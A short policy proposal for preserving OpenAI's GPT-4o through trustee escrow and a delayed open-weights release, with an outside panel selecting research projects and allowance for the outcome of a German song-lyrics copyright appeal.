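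If OpenAI ran a service that gave researchers access to an old model, it would be deciding who may study a model at the centre of lawsuits against the company. An outside panel should therefore choose the projects, and researchers should be free to publish what they find. Because OpenAI would keep the weights secret, researchers would have no protection if it stopped the service or went bankrupt.

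OpenAI could place GPT-4o in escrow with trustees in January 2027 and set a publication date of January 2029. Before publication, an auditor would test the text version for misuse. If it passed, the trustees would publish it under Apache 2.0, as the opensource4o coalition has requested.

The German appeal over song lyrics might be finished by then. If OpenAI lost, it would probably have to train the model not to recite the lyrics or get permission from the songwriters. The trustees would have to postpone publication until it had done one or the other. Former users would get nothing for at least two years, but a binding agreement would stop OpenAI from quietly deleting the only copy.
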